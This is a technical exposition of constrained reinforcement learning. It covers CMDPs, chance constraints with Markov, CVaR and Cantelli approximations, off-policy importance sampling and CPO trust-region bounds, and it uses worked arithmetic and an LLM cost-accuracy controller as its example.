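# Constrained policy optimisation with probabilistic constraints and off-policy correction

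## Constrained reinforcement learning and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take, guided by a numerical reward. Constrained reinforcement learning also requires the program to keep one or more other quantities, such as damage, delay or error, below fixed levels while it collects as much reward as it can. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a new product. Free exploration might teach it the job sooner, but could also break the machine or injure people nearby. Safety is the most common motive for such limits, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole account of safe reinforcement learning on the formal model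 defined below. The model also fits problems where the limit concerns accuracy or quality of service instead of safety.

### The decision problem

At each step, the program is in a *state*, a complete description of the situation. It takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (a number), and moves to a new state. The probability of moving to each possible state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy*, written π, is the rule for selecting actions, and π(a|s) is the probability of selecting action a in state s. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. These definitions follow OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the key concepts of reinforcement learning.

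The rewards of an episode add up to its *return*. If episodes have no fixed end, the sum may not converge, so the usual definition shrinks later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1: a reward t steps away counts γ^t times its face value. J(π) is the expected return, averaged over the chance in both the environment and the policy:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) the aim is simply the policy with the largest J(π). A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) has a second number at each step, the *cost* c, with its own expected total J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] and a limit d. The problem becomes:

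maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Achiam and colleagues allow for several costs, each with its own limit, and a policy is *feasible* if it keeps every cost at or below its limit. Formally a cost is another reward signal, but while more reward is always better, reducing a cost that is already within its limit does not make a policy more acceptable. J_C(π) is an average, so a feasible policy can still have single episodes whose cost is well above d.

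### A controller for two language models

Si, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, study a controller that answers questions with two language models, a cheap, weaker "base" model and an expensive, stronger "guide" model. In each round, the base model generates its reasoning and an answer. The guide model uses both to check the answer and corrects it if it is wrong. The controller then has three actions: accept the base answer, accept the guide answer, or go to another round, with at most four rounds in total.

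Both models run in every round, whichever answer the controller accepts. Accepting the guide answer therefore costs no more than accepting the base answer, and only asking for another round adds to the cost. The guide model adds fairly little to the cost of a round because it writes very little, and providers tend to charge much less for text a model reads than for text it writes.

The controller does not have access to the full state, which would include whether an answer is correct. It works from an *observation*: the base model's context, the guide model's judgement and uncertainty, the round number, and the guide model's token use so far. Strictly speaking, the problem is therefore partially observable. OpenAI warns that the literature often writes "state" where it means "observation", and the definitions here apply if "state" is read as "observation".

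In CMDP terms, the reward is the negative of the money spent, and the cost is 1 if the episode ends in a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Episodes last at most four rounds, so they need no discounting, and with γ = 1 the expected cost J_C(π) is the share of questions that the controller gets wrong. With d = 0.1, the controller must answer at least nine in ten questions correctly. Si and colleagues use "cost" for the money, but below, "cost" always means the quantity under the limit, and the money is called "spending".

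The actual requirement is looser. The system may return a set of answers, and it succeeds if the set contains the correct one. A question also does not count against the system if no sequence of actions could have produced the correct answer. This version uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for building such sets with a stated probability of success. The single-answer version is enough to define the terms.

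### Why state a limit at all

The obvious alternative is a penalty, where the controller minimises spending plus a chosen weight of w cents for every wrong answer. In an invented example (own arithmetic), the limit on wrong answers is 10%. Stopping after one round costs 1 cent per question and leaves 20% of answers wrong, while always going to a second round costs 2 cents and leaves 8% wrong. The penalised totals are 1 + 0.20w and 2 + 0.08w, which are equal at w ≈ 8.33. For any smaller weight, the best policy is to stop after one round, with twice the permitted errors, and for any larger weight it is to always buy the second round, which is more accurate than the limit requires. The cheapest policy that meets the limit is to buy the second round for five questions in six, chosen at random, at an average of 1.83 cents. No weight makes this the only best policy, because even at w ≈ 8.33 it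 ties with every other mixture of the two.

If the provider doubles its prices, the break-even weight also doubles, to about 16.7. A weight of 10 then gives 20% errors instead of 8%, although the requirement hasn't changed. The 10% limit means the same thing at either price.

These figures exaggerate the difficulty. A real controller can keep the second round for doubtful questions, so it has many policies between the two extremes, and some weight would probably bring it close to 10%. But someone has to find that weight, and find it again when prices or models change. Ties are also a problem in theory. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) contains a two-state problem in which the best policy has to randomise. Merging the rewards does not recover that policy, even with the optimal weight, because non-random policies score equally well on the merged reward.

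Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that a weight sets how much of one goal can be traded for another, whereas a limit sets the level that one of them must reach. They would still use penalties for preferences that have no clear threshold, which seems right. If the controller's operator would merely like fewer errors, a weight describes that preference better than an arbitrary 10% limit.

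### Value and advantage

Improving a policy means making some actions more likely and others less, and the usual yardstick for this is the advantage. The *value* V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if π selects every action. The action-value Q^π(s,a) is the same quantity if the first action is a and π takes over afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

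A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average in that state. All three quantities are defined the same way for cost, with c in place of r, so a positive *cost advantage* means the action has a higher expected cost than average. Algorithms usually have to learn the values from data, and the learned estimate is called a *critic*.

The following figures are invented, and the arithmetic was done for this report. They describe the controller at one point in an episode, assuming that another round leads to 1 cent of further spending on average and that all later choices follow the current policy.

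| Action | Current probability | Chance of a wrong final answer | Cost advantage | Reward advantage (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept base answer | 0.6 | 0.20 | +0.045 | +0.1 |
| Accept guide answer | 0.3 | 0.10 | −0.055 | +0.1 |
| Another round | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.105 | −0.9 |

The cost value of the state is the average chance of error, 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.155, and each action's cost advantage is its chance of error minus that average. Shifting probability from the base answer to the guide answer is free and reduces errors. Shifting it to another round reduces errors further but costs money, so the controller should shift only as much as it needs to bring the average chance of error below the limit d.

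These advantages are exact only for a change at this one decision. If the policy changes everywhere, it will lead to different states, and the table will no longer be accurate. This is the main reason many algorithms allow only a small change at each update.

### How far apart two policies are

A small change needs a measure of distance, and the common choice is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). For two probability distributions P and Q over the same actions it is

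KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) ),

where the sum runs over the actions. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Let the old policy give the three actions probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), as in the table, and let a new policy give them (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Then (own arithmetic):

KL(new‖old) = 0.3 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 1 + 0.4 ln 4 ≈ 0.347

KL(old‖new) = 0.6 ln 2 + 0.3 ln 1 + 0.1 ln 0.25 ≈ 0.277

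KL(new‖old) and KL(old‖new) differ because the first distribution supplies the weights in the average. KL(new‖old) is large when the new policy often takes an action that was rare under the old one, and KL(old‖new) is large when the new policy almost never takes an action that used to be common.

The gap between the two divergences can become infinite when a probability reaches zero. Suppose the new policy assigns zero probability to asking for another round and splits the rest in the old proportions, giving (2/3, 1/3, 0). Then KL(new‖old) is only about 0.105, but KL(old‖new) is infinite because it includes the term 0.1 ln(0.1/0). A cap on KL(old‖new) therefore rules out dropping any action that the old policy takes, while a cap on KL(new‖old) permits that but rules out adding an action that the old policy never took.

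Papers differ on the order of the two policies in the KL divergence. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) limits KL(old‖new), while Achiam and colleagues, who extend this kind of method to CMDPs, limit KL(new‖old). Both average the divergence over the states that the old policy visits and require the average to stay within a bound δ. The policies that satisfy the bound form the *trust region*.

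The order of the two policies in the KL divergence hardly matters for small steps. Moving from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.56, 0.3, 0.14) gives about 0.0085 in one order and 0.0077 in the other (own arithmetic). Si and colleagues set δ = 0.01, which would allow this step in either order. Moving from the same starting point to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) gives a divergence around thirty times that limit.

### Data from another policy

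The *behaviour policy* μ is the policy that produced the data, and the *target policy* π is the one being evaluated or improved. Data are *on-policy* if these are the same policy and *off-policy* if they differ. (Achiam and colleagues instead use μ for the distribution of starting states, and OpenAI uses it for a policy without randomness.) Off-policy data are useful for the controller because every logged question has already cost money, and it would be wasteful to discard last week's logs each time the policy changes.

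Those logs contain the wrong mixture of actions, however. *Importance sampling* is the standard correction, which Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2021), in *Importance Sampling in Reinforcement Learning with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, describe as a way to evaluate an expectation under one policy with data from another. It multiplies each logged outcome by the *importance ratio*

π(a|s) / μ(a|s).

Let μ be the old policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and π the new one (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The ratio for the action "another round" is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, so each logged instance of that action counts four times. The ratio is 0.5 for the base answer and 1 for the guide answer.

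With the error chances from the table, the plain average over the logs is 15.5% wrong. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 4 × 0.05 = 11%, which is exactly the error rate the new policy would have at this decision if all later choices stayed the same (own arithmetic). The correction works only if μ gives some probability to every action that π can take, because weighting can't replace actions missing from the logs. The estimate also depends heavily on rare entries. Here a tenth of the log carries 40% of the weight, so a few unrepresentative questions could change the result substantially.

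The existing guarantees cover narrower conditions than the controller needs. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far a single update can overshoot its limit, but the limit is on an expected cost and the data come from the policy being updated. Si and colleagues keep the KL bound on each step, but they want a stated probability that the returned set contains the correct answer, and they correct for data from a different policy. The existing guarantees don't establish what still holds under these conditions.

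## Writing a probability as a constraint

A limit on the average cost of an episode does not limit the chance of a disastrous episode. Suppose a steady policy has a cost of 20 in every episode, and a volatile policy has a cost of zero in 90% of episodes and 200 in the other 10%. Both average 20, so both satisfy or both violate any limit on expected cost. But if a cost above 100 wrecks the machine, the volatile policy wrecks it in one episode out of ten, while the steady policy never does.

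Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, write about chemical plants and remark that satisfying a constraint only on average means, very loosely speaking, violating it half of the time. That is about right if costs spread evenly on both sides of an average that sits at the limit, but it isn't an upper bound. A policy that costs 101 in 99% of episodes and 1 in the rest averages exactly 100, and it exceeds 100 almost every time (own arithmetic). (Their algorithm goes by the abbreviation CCPO but has no connection with Conformal CPO, the algorithm of Si and colleagues.)

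Let C be the total cost of one episode, so that J_C(π) is the average of C. The owner of the fragile machine wants a *probability constraint*, or chance constraint:

P(C > d) ≤ ε

An episode counts as bad if its total cost exceeds d, and ε is the largest allowed probability of a bad episode. With d = 100 and ε = 0.02, at most 2% of episodes may have a total cost above 100.

### The indicator cost

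The direct way to fit this constraint into a CMDP is to replace the cost with an *indicator cost* I, which is 1 if the episode's cost C exceeds d and 0 otherwise. The average of I is 1 × P(C > d) + 0 × P(C ≤ d) = P(C > d), so the probability constraint is the same as E[I] ≤ ε, an ordinary expected-cost constraint with limit ε. The question-answering controller already uses an indicator cost, since its cost only marks wrong answers.

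The indicator is less convenient when the cost builds up over many steps. Whether one more unit of cost matters depends on the total so far, so the state has to include that running total. The indicator also discards most of the information in an episode. If the limit is 100, a total cost of 99 counts the same as 0, and 101 counts the same as 10,000. As the policy gets better at staying under the limit, fewer episodes have an indicator of 1. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe the resulting signal as extremely sparse, and their algorithm, Canary, uses the mean and variance of the cost instead.

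*Value at risk* (VaR) expresses the same limit in units of cost. It is the smallest level that C exceeds with probability at most ε:

VaR_ε = the smallest η for which P(C > η) ≤ ε

Raising η never increases P(C > η), so P(C > d) ≤ ε holds exactly when VaR_ε ≤ d. For the volatile policy, VaR is 200 at ε = 0.02 but 0 at ε = 0.10, because exactly 10% of its episodes have a nonzero cost (own arithmetic). At ε = 0.10 the policy therefore meets the constraint with d = 100, and it would still do so if its bad episodes had a cost of two million instead of 200. This makes a probability constraint the wrong choice when the severity of bad episodes matters.

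### Stricter conditions that are easier to handle

A *safe approximation* is a condition that implies the original constraint, so every policy that meets it is acceptable. It also excludes some acceptable policies, which may reduce the reward. A *relaxation* is a looser condition that every acceptable policy meets. Some unacceptable policies meet it too, so the chosen policy may be unsafe.

The expected-cost constraint J_C(π) ≤ d differs from both of these. The volatile policy meets an average limit of 100 but breaks the 2% limit. A policy with zero cost in 99% of episodes and a cost of 20,000 in the rest meets the 2% limit, but its average cost of 200 exceeds the limit of 100 (own arithmetic).

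Tightening the average limit far enough does produce a safe approximation, provided costs are never negative. If an episode costs more than d, then I = 1 and C/d is above 1. Otherwise I = 0 and C/d is at least 0. So I ≤ C/d in every episode, and taking averages gives *Markov's inequality*, with m short for the mean cost J_C(π):

P(C > d) ≤ m/d

The condition m ≤ εd therefore guarantees P(C > d) ≤ ε. At ε = 0.02, it limits m to 0.02d, one-fiftieth of the ordinary average limit of d.

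*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst share ε of episodes. For the volatile policy it is 200 at ε = 0.10. At ε = 0.20 it is 100, because half of the worst fifth of episodes cost 200 and the other half cost nothing (own arithmetic). Tangri and Calliess use a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev,

CVaR_ε = min over η of { η + E[(C − η)⁺] / ε },

where (C − η)⁺ is the excess of C over η, or 0 if there is none. VaR is one of the values of η that attain the minimum.

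The condition CVaR_ε ≤ d is also a safe approximation. If η attains the minimum, the condition becomes E[(C − η)⁺] ≤ ε(d − η). Every episode that costs more than d exceeds η by more than d − η, so (d − η) P(C > d) is at most E[(C − η)⁺], and so at most ε(d − η). Dividing by d − η gives P(C > d) ≤ ε. (If η = d, the average excess over d is zero, so no episode exceeds d.) This applies Markov's argument to the excess over η instead of the whole cost. With η = 0 and non-negative costs, the bracket in the formula equals m/ε, so any policy that passes Markov's condition also passes the CVaR condition.

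*Cantelli's inequality* uses the mean m and the standard deviation σ and holds for any distribution that has both. For every λ > 0,

P(C − m ≥ λ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + λ²).

The proof is again Markov's inequality, this time for a square. For any t ≥ 0, an episode with C − m ≥ λ has (C − m + t)² ≥ (λ + t)². The average of (C − m + t)² is σ² + t², so the probability is at most (σ² + t²)/(λ + t)². Choosing t = σ²/λ makes this as small as possible and gives the stated bound. Setting λ = d − m and requiring the bound to be at most ε leads to

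m + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ d.

Tangri and Calliess write the condition in squared form, (1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (d − m)², and add m ≤ d as a separate constraint. They need the second constraint because squaring removes the sign of d − m. With d = 100, σ = 10 and ε = 0.02, a policy with an average cost of 170 would satisfy the squared form alone (own arithmetic).

The Cantelli condition is stricter than the CVaR condition. Tangri and Calliess derive this from earlier results on worst-case distributions, but it can also be shown directly. If the worst share ε of episodes averages a above the overall mean m, the rest must average εa/(1 − ε) below it. These two gaps alone contribute εa²/(1 − ε) to the variance σ², so a is at most σ√(1/ε − 1). CVaR_ε = m + a is therefore at most the left-hand side of the Cantelli condition. This means that every policy that meets the Cantelli condition also meets the CVaR condition,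 and every policy that meets the CVaR condition meets the probability constraint.

The Markov and Cantelli conditions do not nest in the same way, because a policy can satisfy Markov's and fail Cantelli's. Suppose a policy has a cost of 200 in 1% of episodes and zero otherwise, which gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 19.9. With d = 100 and ε = 0.02, it just satisfies Markov's condition, but the left-hand side of Cantelli's is about 141, above the limit of 100 (own arithmetic).

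### How much the stricter conditions give up

Let d = 100, σ = 10 and ε = 0.02. The table lists the highest mean cost that each condition permits (own arithmetic).

| Condition | Requirement | Highest permitted mean |
|---|---|---|
| The probability constraint itself, Gaussian costs | m + 2.05σ ≤ d | 79.5 |
| CVaR, Gaussian costs | m + 2.42σ ≤ d | 75.8 |
| Cantelli, any distribution | m + 7σ ≤ d | 30 |
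| Markov, any non-negative costs | m ≤ εd | 2 |

If costs are Gaussian, the CVaR constraint is slightly conservative, while Cantelli's is far more so. With σ = 10, Cantelli's inequality limits the mean cost to 30, although a policy with that mean would exceed 100 only about once in 800 billion episodes. Cantelli's limit does rise as costs become less variable, reaching 65 at σ = 5, whereas Markov's limit is 2 regardless of σ.

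The gap between 79.5 and 30 comes from not knowing the shape of the distribution. Tangri and Calliess note that no bound based only on the mean and variance can be tighter and still hold for every distribution. For example, a policy with a mean cost of 35 and a standard deviation of 10 could be harmless, but it could also cost about 100.2 in 2.3% of episodes and 33.5 in the rest, which breaks the limit (own arithmetic).

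A Gaussian cost distribution is a common assumption, but it can badly underestimate the violation rate. In two of Tangri and Calliess's simulated tasks, the limit ended up 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations above the mean cost. A Gaussian distribution would give violation rates of around 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, but the actual rates were 0.2% and 1.1%, about two million and thirty thousand times higher. Cantelli's bound at the same distances is 2.6% and 3.8% (own arithmetic), which is too high in both tasks, but overestimating the violation rate is safer than underestimating it.

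### Whole episodes and single steps

So far the bad event has been a high total cost. In robotics and process control, it is more often a single unsafe step, such as one where the robot touches an obstacle or the pressure exceeds its limit. The constraint can require that the probability of being in an unsafe state is at most ε at each step, or that the probability of any unsafe step in the whole episode is at most ε.

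These differ a great deal. If an episode has 20 steps, each unsafe with probability 2%, the share of episodes with at least one unsafe step depends on how the unsafe steps are distributed. It is 2% if they always fall in the same episodes, 33% if steps fail independently, and 40% if no episode has more than one unsafe step (own arithmetic).

Petsagkourakis and colleagues constrain the probability that several physical constraints all hold throughout an episode. They write each constraint as a quantity that must not be positive and take the largest value over all constraints and steps. The episode is safe exactly when this maximum is zero or less, so the joint limit can be written as a limit on the expectation of an indicator of that event.

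The usual shortcut is the *union bound*: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. To keep the risk over a 20-step episode below 2%, it is enough to keep the risk at each step below 0.1%. If the steps are independent, this limit is barely stricter than necessary, since a 0.1% risk at each step gives a true risk of 1.98% over the episode. The limit is much stricter than necessary when failures last for many steps. If a robot that enters a danger zone stays there for 10 steps, the sum counts the same episode ten times, so the shortcut permits such episodes only 0.2% of the time instead of 2% (own arithmetic).

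Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, compare the whole-episode limit with limits on the average number of unsafe steps, which they call cumulative constraints. Let U be the number of unsafe steps in an episode of n steps. If the episode is safe, U = 0, and otherwise U lies between 1 and n. Taking averages,

P(U ≥ 1) ≤ E[U] ≤ n · P(U ≥ 1).

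The left half is the union bound, since E[U] is the sum of the per-step risks. It makes E[U] ≤ ε a safe approximation of the whole-episode limit, and the right half makes E[U] ≤ nε a relaxation of that limit. Chen and colleagues state both as lower limits on the average share of safe steps, 1 − ε/n for the strict version (E[U] ≤ ε) and 1 − ε for the loose one (E[U] ≤ nε). With 20 steps and ε = 0.02, the loose version allows an average of 0.4 unsafe steps per episode, so 40% of episodes could have one (own arithmetic).

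Both versions are expected-cost constraints, so standard CMDP methods apply to them. Chen and colleagues bound the reward that the strict version sacrifices. If R_strict is the best reward under the strict version and R* the best under the whole-episode limit, then

R_strict ≤ R* ≤ R_strict + λε(n − 1)/n.

Here λ is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the strict constraint, the rate at which the best reward rises as the required share of safe steps falls. The strict and loose versions differ by ε(n − 1)/n in that share, and R* lies between their best rewards. The rate can't increase as the constraint loosens, so λ times the difference is an upper bound on the gain. The proof assumes that the policy class can represent any policy. For long episodes the bound is close to λε. A small ε doesn't guarantee a small bound because, as Chen and colleagues point out, λ depends on ε. If the last bit of safety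 is very hard to achieve, λ may be large when ε is small.

The theorem puts an upper bound on the benefit of working with the probability directly, but it doesn't show that there is a benefit, since R* may equal R_strict. The evidence for one comes from a simulated navigation task in which an agent must reach a goal without touching obstacles. Chen and colleagues trained policies with a range of penalty weights and tested them on 500 episodes. At equal safety, policies trained with the whole-episode formulation earned a higher reward overall. The bound shrank as safety rose when the policy was flexible, but it didn't noticeably shrink with a much simpler policy, a longer episode and a single obstacle. The simpler policy also fits the theorem's assumption poorly.

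Their second test, a simulated lunar lander that must keep its speed below 0.9 throughout, is weaker evidence. The unconstrained policy was safe in 84.3% of episodes, the cumulative version in 89.3% and the whole-episode version in 93.7%, averaged over ten training runs. Both constrained versions used a penalty weight of 150, but the weight multiplies a different quantity in each, so part of the gap in safety between them may come from a difference in the penalty's effective strength.

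### A gradient for the probability of staying safe

Most policies in this field are neural networks or similar functions with adjustable parameters θ. Training them requires a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to θ raises a quantity fastest. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers have favoured cumulative constraints partly because they had no readily available expression for the gradient of the probability of staying safe.

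The expression follows from a standard identity. Let G be 1 if every step of the episode is safe and 0 otherwise, so that the probability of staying safe is the sum of G × p over all possible episodes, where p is the probability of the episode. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of ln p. And p is a product of the starting probability, the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, of which only the action probabilities depend on θ. Hence

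∇P(safe) = E[ G · Σ ∇ ln π(a|s) ],

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode. (Chen and colleagues reach the same formula through a recursion over the steps.) The program runs some episodes, keeps the safe ones, and makes the actions in them more likely.

The ordinary policy gradient for reward weights each action only by the rewards that come after it. Here the weight depends on the whole episode, because one unsafe step makes the whole episode unsafe. An unsafe episode has G = 0 and adds nothing to the gradient estimate, so most of the data are unused early in training, when most episodes are unsafe.

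Chen and colleagues therefore offer another version of the formula, which replaces G at each step with the product of two factors. The first is 1 if the episode has been safe up to that step and 0 otherwise. The second is the probability of staying safe from then on, given the current state and action. The average is the same, but an episode that fails at step 15 still provides information about the first 14 steps. This version needs a critic to estimate the second factor. In the navigation task, the critic was a simple function of the distance to the nearest obstacle, with two learned parameters. A harder task would need a better critic, and any error in the critic would bias the gradient.

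The paper proves that the replacement lowers the variance of the sums without the ∇ ln π terms, but describes the same claim for the full gradient as only an intuition. In five training runs of the navigation task, the version with the critic reached its 95% safety target faster and with less variation than the version without it.

A simpler way to use the failures is to replace G with G − 1. This leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged because the sum of the ∇ ln π terms averages to zero over all episodes. G − 1 is 0 for a safe episode and −1 for an unsafe one, so the program learns only from failures and makes the actions in them less likely. When failures are rare, this is usually much less noisy, because the many safe episodes no longer add random terms that cancel only on average. But the estimate then depends on how many failures the batch happens to contain.

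### Noise in the estimates

An algorithm has to estimate the true violation rate p from the share of violations in a batch of N episodes. The standard error of that estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). With p = 0.02 and N = 100, this is 0.014, or 70% of p, and about 13% of batches contain no violations. A policy with a true rate of 4% would show two violations or fewer in 23% of batches of this size, and so appear to meet a 2% limit. For p = 0.02, reducing the standard error to 10% of p takes 4,900 episodes (own arithmetic).

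Petsagkourakis and colleagues address this by replacing the raw share with a confidence bound. Each episode either satisfies the constraints or doesn't, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, and the Clopper–Pearson method converts that count into a lower bound on the true probability of safety. An operator needs 149 episodes in a row without a violation to claim a violation rate of at most 2% with 95% confidence (own arithmetic). To raise the lower bound to the required probability, they tighten the physical constraints by a margin, or backoff, and search for the smallest margin that works. The confidence level applies only to one fixed policy tested on one fresh batch of episodes, so a search that tests many policies is more likely to pass an unsafe one by luck.

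Tangri and Calliess ask how quickly the noise grows as the limit becomes stricter. They measure the noise by the *relative variance*, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. In the 2% example, this is 0.7², or 0.49.

Suppose an estimate is the average over N independent episodes of a statistic that is non-zero in a share q of them. Let R be the mean square of the statistic in those episodes divided by the square of its mean there. The estimate's relative variance is then (R/q − 1)/N. For the indicator, R = 1 and q = p, which gives (1 − p)/(pN), again 0.49. If R stays bounded, the noise depends mainly on qN, the expected number of episodes in which the statistic is non-zero.

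| Constraint | Episodes that contribute | Their share | Relative variance, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Cost above d | p | 1/(pN) |
| CVaR | Cost above VaR | ε | 1/(εN) |
| Cantelli | Any positive cost | f | 1/(fN) |

Here f is the probability that an episode has any cost. If a policy violates the limit in 1% of episodes, ε is 2%, and every episode costs something, then in a batch of 100, on average one episode informs the indicator, two inform CVaR and all 100 inform Cantelli (own arithmetic). As ε shrinks towards zero, p has to shrink with it, and the relative variance of the indicator and CVaR grows without bound. Cantelli's doesn't depend on ε at this rate.

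The rates apply to both the value of the constraint and its gradient, but they rest on several assumptions. Costs are non-negative, the estimates are plain averages without a critic, and the limit d and the VaR are positive. The cost distribution has no point mass at the VaR, so exactly a share ε of episodes has a higher cost. It follows that f is greater than ε, which Tangri and Calliess call a dense cost. R must stay bounded as p and ε shrink. For Cantelli, the terms for the mean and the mean square can have opposite signs, and they must not nearly cancel.

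Tangri and Calliess also assume that the slack, ε − p, stays in proportion to the part of the constraint that comes from the sample. An algorithm relies more on the slack than on p itself, and without this assumption the relative variance of the estimated slack grows without bound as the slack approaches zero, whatever the method. The assumption is reasonable for a comparison, but optimisation tends to push policies up to the limit. At p = 0.018 and ε = 0.02, a batch of 100 gives a standard error more than six times the slack (own arithmetic). The gradient rates do not need this assumption.

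If costs have a fixed maximum and the slack stays constant, the value of the CVaR constraint becomes easier to estimate as ε shrinks, because all the costs in the tail lie close together, but its gradient still becomes noisier. The rate for Cantelli assumes an estimate that uses the true mean. In practice, an algorithm has to use the sample mean, which introduces a small bias. The rate for the constraint value still holds to leading order, but for the gradient only the upper bound holds, under one extra condition.

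The bound on R is the most questionable assumption. Suppose nearly every episode costs 20, but one in a thousand costs 1,000. The cost is dense (f = 1), yet R for the squared cost is about 510. With 100 episodes, the relative variance of the mean square is about 5, which is still about half that of the indicator for the rare event. About 90% of such batches contain no high-cost episode, so the policy's cost appears constant (own arithmetic). Cantelli's advantage is greatest when ordinary episodes help predict the bad ones, for instance when a robot's energy use varies smoothly and sometimes goes too high.

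Using the mean and variance doesn't help the question-answering controller. Its cost is already an indicator, so f is the error rate, and the mean and variance add no information. The same is true of coverage, where a returned set either contains the right answer or doesn't. For the controller, the remaining ways to reduce the noise are to answer more questions or reuse the logs of earlier policies.

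## The trust-region update for expected-cost constraints

Even an algorithm that discards its logs after every update must choose the next policy before that policy has run, so it has to estimate the next policy's reward and cost from data collected by the current one. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, chooses policies this way under limits on expected cost. It extends trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues developed for problems without a cost limit. At each update, CPO selects the policy with the highest estimated reward among those in the trust region whose estimated cost is within the limit.

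### One policy's return from another policy's advantages

Let π be the current policy and π′ a candidate to replace it. Suppose π′ runs an episode, and each of its actions receives the old policy's advantage A^π as a score. The advantage is the average of r + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s), where s′ is the next state. When these terms are added up along the episode, each discounted by γ^t, every value cancels except the first, V^π(s₀). What remains is the episode's return minus V^π(s₀), which averages J(π′) − J(π). Hence

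J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A^π(s,a) ], with s from ρ_π′ and a from π′.

Here ρ_π′(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s) is the discounted share of time that π′ spends in state s. These shares add up to 1, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) is needed to restore the discounted length of the episode. The identity also holds for cost, with A_C and J_C in place of A and J.

The identity is exact, but its states come from π′, which has not run yet. CPO uses the old policy's states instead:

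surrogate cost = J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_C^π(s,a) ], with s from ρ_π and a from π′.

The importance ratio π′(a|s)/π(a|s) reweights actions sampled from π to match their probabilities under π′. At π′ = π, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true cost, so it is accurate for very small policy changes. A larger change leads π′ to states that π seldom visits, and the surrogate does not account for this shift.

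### How wrong the surrogate can be

The *total variation* between two action distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.56, 0.3, 0.14) it is 0.04. Two policies π and π′ can be run side by side with shared randomness, so that they choose different actions as rarely as possible. In any given state, the total variation is then the probability that their actions differ. If the average total variation is τ at every step, the probability that they have chosen different actions by step t is at most tτ.

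The state probabilities at step t then differ by at most 2tτ in total. Let M_C be the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign:

M_C = max over s of | E_{a∼π′}[ A_C^π(s,a) ] |

The surrogate's error at step t is at most 2tτM_C. The discounted sum of the step numbers, Σ tγ^t, is γ/(1 − γ)², so the total error is at most

2τ · M_C · γ/(1 − γ)².

Achiam and colleagues prove this with matrices and don't need τ to be constant, since they define it as the average divergence over the states in ρ_π. This average over visited states can be estimated from a batch of data, unlike the largest divergence in any state, which earlier bounds used.

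*Pinsker's inequality* bounds total variation in terms of the KL divergence: TV ≤ √(KL/2). In the example above, KL(new‖old) is 0.0085, so the bound is 0.065, while the true total variation is 0.04 (own arithmetic). An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so limiting the mean KL divergence to δ keeps τ at or below √(δ/2) and the surrogate's error at or below √(2δ) · M_C · γ/(1 − γ)². Total variation is symmetric, so these bounds hold for either order of the two policies in the KL divergence.

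### The guaranteed update and the practical one

One way to use the bound is to add it to the surrogate. With D short for the mean KL divergence, the constraint becomes

surrogate cost + β√D ≤ d, where β = √2 · M_C · γ/(1 − γ)²,

and a similar term lowers the surrogate reward. The left side is never below the true cost, so every new policy meets the limit. The reward never falls either. The current policy always qualifies, provided that it meets the limit itself.

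The trouble is the size of the steps. Let γ = 0.99 and M_C = 0.01, and let the current cost be 1 below the limit. Then β is 140, and even an update that leaves the surrogate cost unchanged can have a KL divergence of at most 0.00005, about one two-hundredth of the usual δ = 0.01 (own arithmetic). CPO therefore drops both penalty terms and uses a trust region:

maximise E[ A^π(s,a) ] subject to surrogate cost ≤ d and D ≤ δ.

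This allows much larger steps, but the new policy can now break the limit by as much as the surrogate can be wrong:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · M_C · γ/(1 − γ)²

For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying M_C is about 1,400 (own arithmetic). If the constraint limits the probability of a bad episode to 2%, the bound exceeds 100%, and is therefore uninformative, once M_C is above 0.0007. The small step from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.56, 0.3, 0.14) changes the expected cost at that one decision by 0.006, more than eight times that threshold.

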